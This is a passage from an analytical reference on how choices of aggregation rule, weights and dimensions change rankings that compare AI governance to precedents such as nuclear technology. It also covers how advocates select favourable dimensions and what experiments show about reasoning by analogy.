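AI's scores at the end of 2026 do not all point to the same precedent. The chokepoint for frontier training looks like the one for nuclear technology, but AI's fast diffusion and private developers do not fit that precedent. Producing a single ranking requires deciding how much each dimension counts and how to combine the scores. The OECD handbook treats weights as value judgements, whatever statistical method produced them. Equal weights are a judgement too, and the handbook warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence about what matters.

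### Four ways to combine scores

The most common rule is the weighted sum. The author multiplies each score by the weight of its dimension and adds up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights add up to 1 and set how many points on one feature make up for a point lost on another, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. If verifiability has a weight of 0.4 and pace of change has 0.2, a precedent that loses one point on verifiability can make up for it with two points on pace.

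With a geometric mean, a high score on one indicator makes up for less of the low scores on others than it does with an ordinary average. The OECD handbook gives the example of two countries scored on four indicators, one with 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6 on all four. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

Sometimes no strength should make up for a weakness. An inspectorate will fail if its inspectors cannot enter the sites, however well governments fund it. An author can reflect this by giving each precedent the score of its worst dimension, or by requiring a minimum score on a dimension before the other scores count. Using only the worst dimension ignores most of the table, since a precedent with scores of 1, 4, 4 and 4 ties with one that scores 1 throughout.

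Outranking methods compare the cases two at a time. In the handbook's version, the support for A over B is the total weight of the dimensions on which A scores higher, plus half the weight of those on which they tie. The final ranking is the ordering with the most support across all pairs. The weights measure importance in this method because a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of three. Ignoring the size of a lead is also the method's main drawback.

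Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally weighted dimensions rank the precedents A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three dimensions. Some outranking methods don't force every pair into an order. In the version of ELECTRE III described in *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020), two options can be incomparable, which might be a sensible result for some pairs of precedents.

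The choice of aggregation rule can greatly affect a ranking. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents and internet use. With equal weights, South Korea comes fifth under a weighted sum, ninth under the pairwise rule and sixteenth under a geometric mean.

The handbook also varies several choices at once, including the aggregation rule, the weights and which indicator to leave out. On average, countries move almost three places from their original rank. The choice of rule alone explains about a quarter of the variation in that average shift, and the weighting method alone about 4 per cent, although weights have a larger effect in combination with other choices. The ranking becomes much more stable once the analysts settle on a weighted sum. An author should therefore decide whether strengths may offset weaknesses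 before arguing about exact weights.

### The Tragedy Index under each rule

The Tragedy Index uses a geometric mean, which normally limits how far a high grade on one condition can make up for a low grade on another. The limit is weaker here because the grades are coded as powers of ten. The index therefore produces the same ranking as an equally weighted sum of grades from 1 to 4, and one step up on any condition exactly cancels one step down on another.

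If the four grades counted as 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the order would stay the same, but AI would score about 12 and the next three domains 8 each, so AI's lead would shrink from four times the next score to one and a half times. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) proves a similar result for geometric means of pairwise comparisons and shows that the order can change under another popular method. Its example comes from a NASA manual on the living quarters of a planned lunar station. Astronauts marked which of two features was more important, and the manual converted each mark into the number 2. When Mazurek and Calvo replaced the 2 with a 6 for the first six features, trash removal and the room table swapped places under the method NASA used, even though the astronauts' opinions were the same.

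These are the results for the four highest-scoring domains in the index. The recalculations in this section are original to this reference and use the grades in *The Tragedy of Productivity*.

| Domain | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean of the coded grades | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 3,981 | 6,400 | Extreme | High |
| Security (nuclear-age rivalry) | 1,000 | 4,402 | Extreme | Low |
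| Bank runs | 1,000 | 2,620 | Extreme | Medium |
| Climate change | 1,000 | 2,620 | Extreme | Medium |

AI ranks first under three of the rules. Scoring each domain by its highest grade produces a tie between these four and antibiotic resistance. The lowest grade is relevant if negotiators need only one favourable condition to get started, such as the small number of nuclear powers. AI looks especially hard by that standard because none of its conditions is graded below High.

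The tie at 1,000 disappears under two other aggregation rules. An arithmetic mean puts security well ahead because its two Extreme grades contribute 10,000 each. The pairwise rule also puts security first, followed by bank runs and then climate change, with each domain getting 60 per cent of the support against any below it. Neither result shows that nuclear rivalry is harder to manage than climate change, but the "equally hard" result depends on one formula, so an author shouldn't base an argument on it.

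### When adding a precedent reverses the order

Adding a case to a matrix can reverse the order of two cases already in it, a problem known as rank reversal. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) showed how this could happen in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method that can score each option by its share of a column's total.

In this invented example, an author scores precedents from 1 to 9 for their resemblance to AI on each of three equally weighted dimensions, then divides each score by its column's total. The last two columns of the table show each precedent's average share before and after the author adds shipping.

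| Precedent | Scores | Average share without shipping | Average share with shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Aviation | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Finance | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Shipping | 9, 1, 9 | – | 0.29 |

Aviation is the best match for AI until shipping, which has the same scores as aviation, is added to the table. Nuclear technology then ranks first by a comfortable margin, although the information about nuclear technology, aviation and AI has not changed.

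The ranking changes because adding shipping raises the first column's total from 11 to 20, but the second's only from 11 to 12. A point in the first column, where aviation is strong, therefore loses almost half its value, while a point in the second keeps most of it. The weights are still numerically equal, but they now apply to different units. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) traces such reversals to this link between scaling and weighting the scores, and shows how to avoid reversals by adjusting the scaling and weights together.

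Some reversals may be reasonable. Mazurek and Calvo report that Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. A shopper might value an unusual coat less after finding a rack of identical ones. This does not seem to apply to precedents, because adding a shipping regime to the comparison does not make aviation any less like AI.

Fixed scales prevent this kind of reversal. In the Tragedy Index, each grade refers to a written description, so adding an eleventh domain could not change the order of the existing ten. Dividing each score by the best score in its column also prevents it in the example, where aviation leads 0.70 to 0.67 with or without shipping.

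Awarding points for rank is riskier. In an example in the OECD handbook, four countries get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for their rank on each of seven indicators. Country a gets 13 points, b gets 12, c gets 11 and d gets 6. When d is removed and the others get 2, 1 or 0 points per indicator, their order reverses, with c getting 8, b getting 7 and a getting 6. The same reversal could happen when an author ranks precedents by similarity to AI on every dimension, adds up the positions and then drops a precedent.

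### Overlapping dimensions as hidden weights

Even if every row has the same weight, one fact can count for much more than the rest. The OECD handbook points out that if two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in eight rows. Three of these rows (strategic value, convergence of motives and dual use) draw on AI's combination of military and economic uses. Counting all rows equally gives that combination up to 37.5 per cent of the weight. Merging the three into one would leave six rows and reduce its weight to about 17 per cent.

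Merging the three overlapping rows makes no difference to the comparison with nuclear weapons, because AI's entry is less favourable in every row. In the closer comparison with chemical and biological weapons, AI is clearly worse on reputation, substitutes and the three overlapping rows. Verification and barriers to entry are mixed, and the row on time rests on a conjecture. Merging therefore reduces the rows on which AI is clearly worse from five of eight to three of six, which is half the dimensions rather than most, unless the reader also accepts the conjecture about time.

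The best argument for keeping the rows separate is that the two features affect agreements differently. High strategic value makes a government more tempted to cheat, while inseparable uses make cheating harder to define and detect. A technology could have one feature without the other. An author cannot tell from correlation alone whether two rows are duplicates, and would learn very little from it with only three cases. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet the handbook leaves open whether they measure different aspects of the same development.

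One can test this by imagining that the shared fact were different and seeing which entries would change. If AI had military uses but little economic value, the convergence row would certainly change, and the other two probably would too. The matrix could keep all three rows for description but give them the combined weight of one row.

### Other weights and other grades for AI

The index has five conditions: number of actors, harm to others, incentive to defect, collective loss and enforcement difficulty. Their weights are w₁ to w₅, in that order. The rest of this section numbers the grades from 1 (Low) to 4 (Extreme) and takes their weighted average.

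AI's grade is at least as high as climate change's on all five conditions, so no weighting can put climate change ahead. The two tie if an author gives both incentive and enforcement zero weight.

Security can overtake AI, because it has the higher grade for harm to others. Given AI's leads on three other conditions, that happens only when

w₂ > 2w₁ + w₃ + w₅

If the other four weights are equal, harm to others must carry more than half the total weight. Bank runs overtake AI only when w₁ > w₃ + 2w₄ + w₅. If the other four weights are equal, this also requires the number of actors (w₁) to carry more than half the total. Someone could choose such weights, but they would reflect an unusual theory of why cooperation fails.

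Modest changes to AI's grades have a much bigger effect. If the unit of analysis is frontier training runs, and only the few frontier developers count as actors, the first condition falls from High to Low and AI's index from 3,981 to 1,585. If enforcement for such runs is also graded High instead of Extreme, the index falls to 1,000, level with security, bank runs and climate change.

If a lead would bring large but recoverable advantages, the incentive to defect should also be graded High rather than Extreme, which lowers AI's score to about 631. AI's grades are then Low, High, High, Extreme and High. Security now has an equal or higher grade on every condition, so no weighting can put AI ahead of it. Under an arithmetic mean of the coded grades, AI scores 2,602, also just below bank runs and climate change.

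Dasdan could reply that the original grades describe AI that might make its owner permanently dominant, which would justify an Extreme incentive to defect. That is a fair defence of one grade, but if the other two changes stand, AI still only ties with the other three domains. Someone concerned about misuse of open-weight models would have good reason to reject those changes too.

The dispute over AI's position in this index is therefore mostly about three grades. Reasonable people could disagree about all of them, while only fairly extreme weights reverse the original result. An author with limited time would do better to have independent raters assess the grades than to survey experts about weights.

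### Counting every weighting

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) ranks the options under a very large number of weightings and counts how often each comes first, rather than searching for one correct set of weights. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) credits the method to Lahdelma and colleagues, who published it in 1998. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies SMAA to rankings of countries by AI development.

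For the Tragedy Index, a reader could run a simple version in a spreadsheet:

1. Enter each domain's five grades as numbers from 1 to 4.
2. Draw five random numbers between 0 and 1, and take the negative natural logarithm of each. In most spreadsheets, the formula is =-LN(RAND()).
3. Divide each result by the sum of all five. These are the weights.
4. Calculate every domain's weighted average and record which is highest.
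5. Repeat 10,000 times and calculate the share of draws in which each domain came first.

The logarithms make all weightings equally likely. Dividing five ordinary random numbers by their sum would too often produce weightings in which the five weights are nearly equal.

One draw might produce the random numbers 0.80, 0.10, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. The weights are then about 0.055, 0.563, 0.125, 0.170 and 0.087. AI's weighted average is 3.38 and security's is 3.62. Security scores higher in this draw because more than half the weight fell on harm to others.

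With the original grades, AI comes first in 83.5 per cent of weightings, security in 8.3 per cent and bank runs in 8.2 per cent. Climate change never comes first. These shares are exact, so a simulation with 10,000 draws should usually put AI within about 0.7 percentage points of 83.5. Security should also beat AI, regardless of the other domains, in close to one in twelve draws (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2).

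The next table repeats the calculation with different grades for AI, leaving the other domains unchanged.

| Grades for AI | AI's index | Weightings that put AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 3,981 | 83.5% |
| Few actors | 1,585 | 48.3% |
| Few actors, and enforcement High | 1,000 | 27.4% |
| Few actors, with enforcement and incentive High | 631 | 0% |
| Dasdan's milder profile | 1,585 | 36.0% |

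Two of the profiles have the same index but different shares. In Dasdan's milder profile, climate change has a higher grade for collective loss than AI, so it ranks above AI whenever collective loss has more weight than incentive and enforcement combined. This happens in a quarter of all weightings. The published index is clearly higher for AI than for climate change in both profiles, and it doesn't show that the result in the milder one depends much more on the weights.

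SMAA also shows what priorities would typically lead someone to rank an option first. An option's central weight vector is the average of all the weightings that put it first. With the original grades, security's central weights are about 53 per cent for harm to others, 20 per cent for collective loss, 10 per cent each for incentive and enforcement, and 7 per cent for the number of actors. A reader who finds those priorities odd has a reason to discount security's 8.3 per cent.

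These shares count all weightings equally, including ones that nobody would defend, such as 95 per cent on a single condition, so they are not probabilities that a problem is the hardest. For its pairwise rule, the OECD handbook recommends that no indicator should have more than half the weight, because it would then decide every comparison by itself. Applying the same limit here excludes the extremes and raises AI's share from 83.5 to 92.4 per cent under the original grades. The limit does not raise AI's share in the profile with a score of 631, because security has the advantage there at any weights.

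The same count works for choosing a precedent. In Vermeer's four-row table, nuclear technology matches frontier AI on every row and encryption matches open-weight AI on every row, so no weighting can put another precedent ahead of them in those cases. For accessible AI on controllable hardware, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering tie, and each comes first in a third of all weightings. The winner is the one whose mismatch is on the row with the least weight. For example, someone who cares least about barriers to entry gets nuclear technology, which fails to match only on that row.

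SMAA can vary the scores along with the weights. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists a version for ordered grades, which would suit a scale from Low to Extreme. A rough substitute is to choose at random, with equal odds, between the original and the lower grade for each of AI's three disputed grades before each draw of the weights. AI then comes first about 45 per cent of the time. The equal odds are a judgement, and a reader who is confident that a frontier lead would be decisive, or that inspectors could reliably monitor large training runs, would need different odds.

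## How advocates choose dimensions that favour their precedent

An advocate who already wants a particular governance model can choose dimensions on which its precedent resembles AI, and then has no need to adjust the weights or the scores. Simulating 10,000 different weightings does not correct for this, because a dimension left out of the table has zero weight in all of them.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, so advocates have many to choose from. A single author can also reach several precedents from the same facts about AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares AI with nuclear technology on irreversible risk, with the Industrial Revolution on work and productivity, and with personal computers and the internet on falling costs and wider access. The paper treats all three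 comparisons as true at once, but an advocate could present only the first.

### Four public arguments

| Advocates | Preferred precedent | Dimensions they stress | Dimensions that get less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Hassabis | IAEA | Catastrophic harm, few leading developers | Ease of copying models |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Standards bodies such as ICAO | Range of uses, lack of an input to withhold, gradual gains in value | Size of the worst plausible harm |
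| Signatories of the Mozilla statement | The open internet | Outside scrutiny, concentration of power | Whether a release can be undone |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Electricity, the internet | Slow adoption | Harm from a single early user |

Altman has stressed the risk of catastrophe for several years. Klein and Patrick recount for the Carnegie Endowment that he and two other OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. If the agency would inspect only the most advanced systems, Altman can reasonably give little weight to how easily people copy ordinary models. That choice would be much harder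 to defend if the agency also had to prevent misuse of older models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as a guide too. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, adds that Hassabis has supported a "CERN for AI". The CERN comparison is more selective. It stresses that scientists from many countries would pool their work in one laboratory, but in the version Wasil describes, the laboratory would be highly secure and governments would prohibit the same research everywhere else. CERN has no such monopoly on physics, and its members require it to publish its findings.

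In an AI Frontiers article rejecting the nuclear comparison, Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium. A few firms dominate advanced chips, but Horowitz and Kahn expect this to be temporary. They worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" would take time from more practical standards. They discuss the worst harms only briefly. They say that people should take seriously the risk of AI helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, but that this risk may be hypothetical and that training more physicists could have a similar effect.

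The 2023 Mozilla statement focuses more on who can examine a model. Openness lets outside researchers look for faults and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. These are good reasons for access, but they apply less well to a model with a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress how long organisations take to change the way they work. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and the two expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, since one attacker can use a new model without waiting for the rest of the economy. Against misuse, they propose strengthening society's defences, which they think would work better than trying to stop models from spreading.

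### The Future of Life Institute's scorecard

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a table that scores 17 AI governance proposals on twelve yes-or-no criteria. Seven concern what a proposal would require:

- specific safety measures, even if nobody can enforce them
- registration of AI systems before training and deployment
- independent safety audits
- proof of safety from the developer
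- numerical limits on risk
- liability for harm
- limits on computing power

Three more ask whether the proposal avoids exempting open-source models, large language models and military AI. The last two ask whether it calls for an international regulator and whether it refrains from advocating the replacement of humanity by AI. Counting the ticks gives these totals for some of the proposals:

| Proposal | Criteria met |
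|---|---|
| "Shut it All Down", by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky | 12 |
| The institute's own "Safety Standards Policy" | 11 |
| PauseAI's proposal | 11 |
| Compromise text of the EU AI Act | 8 |
| President Biden's executive order | 6 |
| Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy" | 5 |
| "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by the investor Marc Andreessen | 1 |
| "AI Succession", by the computer scientist Richard Sutton | 0 |

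Nearly every criterion rewards stricter rules, so the strictest proposal was likely to come first. Yudkowsky's proposal meets all twelve, so changing the weights could not put another proposal ahead of it, but changing the criteria could. The institute did not include criteria for enforceability, a realistic chance of adoption or preserving AI's benefits.

An opponent could move the institute's policy above Yudkowsky's by adding two criteria that the policy meets and a shutdown does not, such as allowing companies to keep developing frontier AI within safety limits. Biden's order would need seven such criteria. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that Biden's order was much less strict than a shutdown, which hardly anyone would dispute, but poor evidence about which proposal is best.

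The institute could have chosen criteria that favoured its own policy even more. It included computing limits, a criterion its policy fails. It also included four criteria that a proposal meets by avoiding something, and these account for four of the six ticks for Biden's order and four of the five for Anthropic's policy. Without them, the order would meet two of eight criteria instead of six of twelve, while the institute's policy would meet seven of eight. The institute also defined each criterion and published a score for every AI proposal on every criterion, so critics can recalculate the totals themselves.

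The three precedents below the proposals, the American regulators of drugs, aviation and nuclear power, have six ticks each. They support the claim that strict safety rules are normal in some dangerous industries. A table that also included ordinary software, which companies can usually sell without a regulator's approval, would make strict rules look less normal. A reader choosing between these precedents would need to know whether AI is dangerous in the ways that drugs, aircraft and reactors are, and none of the criteria covers that.

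### Microsoft's comparison of institutions

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) compares ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and several financial bodies. The company invited specialists on these institutions to a workshop at its headquarters and published their case studies. Microsoft concludes that the best question is which functions AI needs, rather than which institution AI most resembles.

Microsoft's main table matches four functions to three purposes of international institutions, taken from Keohane's work. The functions are widening access, building scientific understanding, setting standards and managing global risks. The purposes are spreading information, increasing the consequences of breaking rules and making cooperation easier. Microsoft marks ten of the twelve cells, including every cell for information and cooperation, so the functions differ in the table only in whether they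 increase the consequences of breaking rules.

The more important choice came earlier, when Microsoft picked three outcomes for AI governance to achieve: managing severe risks, making national rules compatible, and giving people broad access to AI. Compatible rules would save money for a company that sells in many countries, and broad access could bring it customers, though both would benefit other people too. But none of the outcomes or functions concerns the market power of AI companies or compensation for people they harm.

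The Future of Life Institute's list covers liability but not access to AI's benefits, and the other organisation's list does the reverse. Someone who read only one list might not notice what it omits.

Some of Microsoft's proposals would burden Microsoft, which is one of the largest providers of computing power. It suggests that governments license companies that provide large amounts of computing power, and require them to identify and report customers who use enough to train highly capable models. These rules could also favour Microsoft, since big companies may be able to afford compliance more easily than small rivals can. The proposals therefore do not settle whether self-interest shaped the list.

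### Evidence that people reason this way

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined whether leaders reason from analogies or only use them to justify decisions they have already made. *Analogies at War* (1992) studies the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam. The lesson of Munich, that appeasement encourages aggressors, could have supported almost any forceful response. Khong argued that the Korean War better explains the gradual escalation President Johnson chose, because his advisers remembered China entering that war when American troops approached its border. The advisers also drew the comparison in private, where they had less need to persuade the public.

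This is fairly good evidence that analogies can influence decisions, although historians cannot test what would have happened in 1965 without the Korean comparison. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) describes the effect of analogies on policymakers as contested. It also cites Ernest May's finding that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind, without checking whether it is relevant.

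The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested the effect of irrelevant similarities in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played in the same position. In the third study, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented international crisis. Some versions included details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others included details that recalled Vietnam. The details influenced the students' recommendations despite having no bearing on what the United States should do.

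The samples were small, and the crisis study appears to have no published direct replication. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), the closest later work, found a much weaker effect. Participants were given one of two lessons about the origins of the Second World War, either that the Versailles treaty was too harsh on Germany or that the Munich agreement was too soft. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory with Iran, and predicted how Iran would behave.

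In the second study, with 392 British participants, the choice of lesson made almost no difference on average. Readers of the Munich lesson expected Iran to behave better after conciliation, by 6.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, although the lesson was that conciliation turns out badly. For readers of the Versailles lesson, the difference was 6.4 points. Across all four studies, the effect of the analogies was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It rose to about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who knew less about the current situation, which might be a reason for concern when officials are new to AI.

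Analogies may be better at winning approval than at changing predictions. In three experiments with 4,444 Americans, Blair and colleagues found that a historical analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the share who thought a president had chosen the best strategy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked equally well. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, similarly found that stories about AI persuaded American state legislators as much as expert information did.

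Experiments on how AI is described also suggest that content matters more than labels. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms. The human terms had little or no effect on readers' views. Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risk, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons, and afterwards saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The nuclear comparison was only part of the warnings, so it may not have caused the change.

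None of these experiments involved building a feature matrix. They make it plausible that a favoured precedent influences which dimensions people choose, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Telling selection from honest emphasis

Every matrix leaves things out, and an author who stresses one dimension may have a good reason. Maas argues in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* that no single description of AI is strictly right or wrong, because the best one depends on which aspect people want to regulate. An author who wants to prevent catastrophes should give a lot of weight to the size of the worst harm. Any set of features can make some pair of cases look alike, so authors have to use the policy question to justify the features they choose.

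Readers can check whether an author applies the same dimensions to every precedent, including the preferred one. Horowitz and Kahn recommend the American drug regulator, ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union as models, but do not apply to them the three tests they use on nuclear technology. Drugs and aircraft have much narrower uses than AI, so the first test, range of uses, counts against these models too. They do better on the other two, because neither industry depends on an input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and a slightly better drug or aircraft is usually only slightly more valuable. The tests therefore still favour Horowitz and Kahn's preferred models, but the range of uses supports that preference less than the article suggests.

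Horowitz and Kahn could answer that they want different bodies to govern AI in different sectors, so no single model has to cover all its uses. They also say their case would be weaker if a breakthrough in superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead. Naming such a condition suggests that their emphasis is honest, because it gives opponents something specific to test.

An advocate's interests are a reason to examine an argument more closely, but they do not show that it is wrong. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports on a talk Altman gave to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, he favoured a body like the IAEA but said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime. A competitor can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone,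 so Altman's position does not show that he is using the nuclear comparison as an excuse to keep racing.

It would be more revealing to see whether OpenAI accepts a specific rule that limits its own models. That may happen soon, since *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with new safeguards before each increase. Company interests also can't fully explain the comparison's appeal, since an essay from the think tank CIRSD lists both Altman and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, as supporters of the comparison. The same essay names several nuclear specialists who advise against relying heavily on the comparison.

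### Testing four remedies

An author who fixes the dimensions before scoring cannot drop one after seeing an awkward result. Fixing them first would not have changed the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, however, because anyone familiar with the proposals could have predicted that a shutdown would meet nearly all the criteria. It would help more if someone else then chose some of the precedents, because the author could not pick dimensions to suit those cases without knowing which they would be.

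Letting opponents add dimensions deals with the list more directly. In this illustration, supporters of the nuclear comparison propose the first two rows and its critics propose the other two:

| Dimension | Frontier AI | Nuclear technology | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause a global catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are there only a few leading developers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do people use it throughout the economy? | Yes | No | Yes |
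| Does its value rise gradually with quality? | Yes | No | Yes |

On the supporters' list, AI matches nuclear technology in both rows and electricity in neither. The critics' list gives the opposite result, so the two precedents tie when the lists are combined. A fifth row, on whether suppliers can withhold an essential input, would break the tie. The answer is "yes" for nuclear technology and "no" for electricity, but the two sides disagree about AI. They would then be arguing about how well chip controls work, which they can investigate separately for the largest training runs and for older capabilities.

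Opponents could also abuse this remedy by adding near-duplicate rows, such as separate ones for AI's use in hospitals, schools and banks. Giving each side the same number of rows would help.

In blind scoring, raters do not know which precedent they are scoring. Gilovich's results are a reason to try it, because removing names and incidental details removes some of the irrelevant associations. Nuclear technology would be hard to disguise, since a description of inspectors measuring a scarce metal would identify it. The organiser could ask raters to guess each precedent and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores. Hiding which verdict the author wants is easier. Neither kind of blinding would have done much to reduce the bias in the institute's scorecard, because most of the ticks follow from the text of the proposals and the bias comes from the choice of criteria.

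Publishing the rejected dimensions takes little effort, and readers can then put them back and count how many are needed to change the ranking. For example, two extra criteria would put the institute's policy ahead of a shutdown. An author could still leave the most awkward dimension off both lists, so this works best when opponents can add their own.

Asking for a long defence of every rejected dimension might not help. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) cites a growing body of research in which having to explain a judgement sometimes made people worse at it. A short reason for each rejected dimension would be enough for opponents to see what is missing and score it themselves.
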